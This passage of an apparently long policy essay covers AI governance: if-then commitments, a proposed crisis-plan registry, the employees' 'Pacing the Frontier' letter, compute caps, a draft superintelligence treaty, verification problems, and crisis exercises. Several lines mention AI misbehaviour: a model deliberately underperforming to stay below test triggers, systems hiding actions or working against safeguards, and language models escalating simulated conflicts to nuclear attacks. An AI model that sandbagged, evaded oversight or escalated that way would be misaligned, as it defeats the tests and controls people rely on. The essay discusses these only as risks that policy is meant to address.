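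The leading companies have had broader commitments for years. They test for dangerous abilities and promise to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would have extended this to the whole industry, so that if one company's model failed a test, other developers would pause related work too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

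It is harder to agree that the time has come to use a safeguard. Under OpenAI's policy, the company would pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. After July, several outside experts thought its models might have reached that level, and OpenAI did not confirm whether they had (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did pause some training, but a company that decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold can find reasons to delay.

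Another weakness, which Mengesha identifies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that each company plans alone. A developer might plan to delete a dangerous model immediately, but investigators would need the records to find out where it has been. A cloud company might plan to cut off a customer whose systems are helping to contain the damage. The companies would discover these conflicts during the emergency.

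Mengesha therefore proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a list of possible crises, chosen by independent experts. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans, which it could keep confidential, for gaps and conflicts. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. No such registry exists yet. A simple exchange of plans could begin within months, but the bonds would probably need a new law.

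The two superpowers never exchanged plans this openly, but other fields have come closer. The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA gives its members a common scale for rating nuclear accidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency.

Companies have reasons to resist specific commitments. A vague promise leaves them free to bargain with regulators and keep up with rivals, and a false alarm can be expensive. Uncertainty also discourages cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avert a climate disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, they stop cooperating, even if they all want to prevent the disaster. Companies might cooperate more if they could see each other's plans.

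### When the sign comes too late

An if-then commitment is useless if the danger arrives before the sign that triggers it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches *H* hours, the horizon doubles every *D* months, and up to *T* months can pass between the last test below the trigger and a working safeguard. For the safeguard to be ready in time, the trigger must be set at a time horizon of at most *H* / 2^(*T*/*D*) hours.

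If a company tests every three months and needs another month to act, *T* is four months. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger must be set at half the dangerous level, or 20 hours if the dangerous level is 40. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger must drop to a quarter of the dangerous level, or ten hours. More frequent tests would help, but nobody knows the dangerous level, and a model that deliberately performs badly could stay below the trigger on every test.

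*Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes another way to choose a trigger. The researchers divide loss of control into five levels according to how it unfolds, and suggest that policymakers use the levels to decide when to step in. At level three, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still reverse the problem. At level four, they may no longer be able to, because a system might be hiding its actions or working against its safeguards. A useful trigger would therefore have to come by level three, and a commitment that requires unmistakable proof might not take effect until level four.

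### Slowing development by agreement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need "the option to buy time". Since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

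The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The list copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies' leaders saw the problem, though only weak evidence of a staff revolt.

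Some critics thought the statement too mild. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it progress but said it barely hints that AI could wipe out humanity. He also thought security measures and oversight would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that many fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

A more practical criticism is that the statement does not explain how anyone would slow AI down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) writes that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try it anyway, perhaps after another incident, and fears they will use a poor method if nobody has worked out a better one. This is Kingdon's point about crises and ready solutions. Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signatories, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good,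 but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

More detailed plans followed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, as some supervisors do at banks, with much the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and later seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in such evaluators and has begun working with them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation including "speed limits" to keep AI research from becoming fully automated.

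On 29 September, nine weeks after the employees' letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The accord could be arranged quickly because it required so little of the companies.

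Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer the most concrete proposal. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable. A cap of 15 per cent would cut that by about three quarters, and the company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap would suit companies better than a halt because they could keep selling their existing products.

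Whether a year would be enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the world needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with Beijing is probably necessary. But an American slowdown could slow China somewhat too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

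Critics also distrust the people proposing this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking would suit the leading company, much as the American plan of 1946 suited the United States. Independent auditors and government rules would each partly answer this objection. Companies may need government rules anyway, because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

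The nuclear test pause that began in 1958 is an encouraging precedent because it lasted almost three years without a treaty. But it collapsed even though the governments could detect each other's large tests. An AI company can train a model without its rivals knowing, so a voluntary slowdown would probably break down sooner unless someone could check that companies were complying.

### Draft treaties and the problem of inspection

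A complete draft saved time in the 1963 test-ban talks, and researchers have begun to write drafts for AI. The most ambitious comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would work as follows:

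- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips.
- Governments would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring.

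These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted computation. Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement, countries would give up useful technology and risk exposing secrets, and the United States would lose its lead. They also accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. They want it ready in case leaders change their minds, and propose reaching it in stages.

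Inspection is the hardest part. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that arms control is so rare because a state will not sign unless it can check that its rival is complying, but the access that reassures it can also reveal the rival's weaknesses. For example, if Washington needed at least six on a ten-point scale of access to trust an agreement, and Beijing would tolerate no more than four, they could not reach one even if both would comply with it.

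Some technologies are harder than others to inspect without exposing secrets. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing much else. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn a factory's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of electricity, so they are fairly easy to find. But the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence, and a rival that saw records of how a country uses them would learn how quickly it could expand its military computing.

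Better technology does not necessarily close the gap. Suppose Beijing will allow access of up to four, and a new sensor lets Washington accept four instead of six. The two sides now have a deal, but if better analysis also lets Washington infer more from the same records, Beijing might lower its limit to three. Daley fears a cycle in which worries about spying reduce access, reduced access leaves doubts about cheating, and opponents at home use those doubts to demand more access. In the test-ban talks, opponents used the theory of enormous underground caverns in much this way.

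Engineers solved a smaller verification problem for the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without taking either missile apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers cannot yet look inside a model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do.

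Monitoring the chips avoids that difficulty. Engineers are working on chips that could prove how much computation they had done without revealing its purpose. Daley wants each side to be able to check exactly what the other has collected and kept. Researchers have tested methods for revealing as little as possible, but so far only on six limited tasks and not against a determined government.

This preparation could start without a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests. Governments do not have two decades for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing that companies and independent scientists could begin unofficially. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that success depends on whether states want restraint and can verify it. A tested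 method alone would therefore not bring about an agreement, but a reluctant government would find it harder to claim that inspection is impossible.

### Practising for a crisis

A crisis exercise lets officials make mistakes without causing a disaster. In June 1983, five months before Able Archer, the American armed forces held a war game called Proud Prophet, which the political scientist Paul Bracken describes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Schelling designed it, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. The game used real war plans, unlike most earlier games.

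One idea tested in the game was that a few limited nuclear strikes would persuade the Soviet Union to stop fighting. The Soviet team took them as an attack on its homeland and responded with everything it had. In the game, half a billion people died in the first exchanges, and at least as many would have died later from radiation and hunger. According to Bracken, officials then dropped several of the ideas they had tested, and the administration spoke more carefully about nuclear war.

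If so, a few weeks of play taught leaders something they could not safely have learned from events. Nobody could take the result as proof that the safeguards worked, as people could with most near misses. However, other things were also pushing Reagan towards caution in 1983, so it's hard to know how much the game contributed. A game can also reflect its designers' assumptions about an enemy. This one was secret, so few people could learn from it, and the Soviet government could not learn from it at all.

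AI exercises have produced more modest results. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two exercises in which officials and companies practised responding to attacks on AI systems. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information, based on lessons from the exercises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The people who ran the games had the impression that races between the teams tended to be destabilising and that cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. Their impressions do not show whether players later behaved differently at work.

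Crisis exercises that use AI to play the other side's officials could mislead participants about how those officials would react. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Those were older models, but the risk could remain with newer ones.

Any government could hold an exercise within weeks without having to show a rival anything. A joint exercise would take longer to arrange but would probably be more useful. American and Chinese officials could practise using the new incident channel and find out, for example, whether anyone in Beijing has permission to answer at three in the morning.

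### Which safeguards can come first

The list below starts with what could work soonest. The times for safeguards that do not yet exist are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | When it could work | What it needs | How much it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis exercises | Within weeks | Officials' time | Not at all |
| 2. Incident reporting | Now in California, January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Developers who look for problems and report them | Very little |
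| 3. If-then commitments | Within months | Someone outside to judge whether the sign has appeared | Not at all until the sign appears, then a great deal |
| 4. Notice of training runs and tests | Within months if voluntary, years if verified | Trust, or records from chip owners | Very little |
| 5. Rules for autonomous craft | Within weeks if declared alone, a year or more if negotiated | Crews who can see violations | Moderately, but only near other forces |
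| 6. Slowing by agreement | A year or more for binding rules | Auditors inside companies, and probably China | A great deal |
| 7. Verified limits on training | Several years | Inspectors, chip records and political will | Most of all |

Exercises, reports and notices can be set up quickly because they leave everyone free to keep developing AI. They would help people recognise and manage an emergency, but they would not stop a company from building a dangerous model. The safeguards that could do so need the most inspection, and the leading country has the most to lose by accepting them.

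If-then commitments, which could require a long pause if an agreed warning sign appears, are a partial way around this. A company or government gives up nothing on the day it signs, and it may expect a rival to reach the trigger first. The leader may realize that it is more likely to get there first itself, since it will usually be the first to develop a dangerous ability. A trigger based on loss of control, which several leading companies have already experienced in tests, may therefore be easier to agree on than one based on ability.
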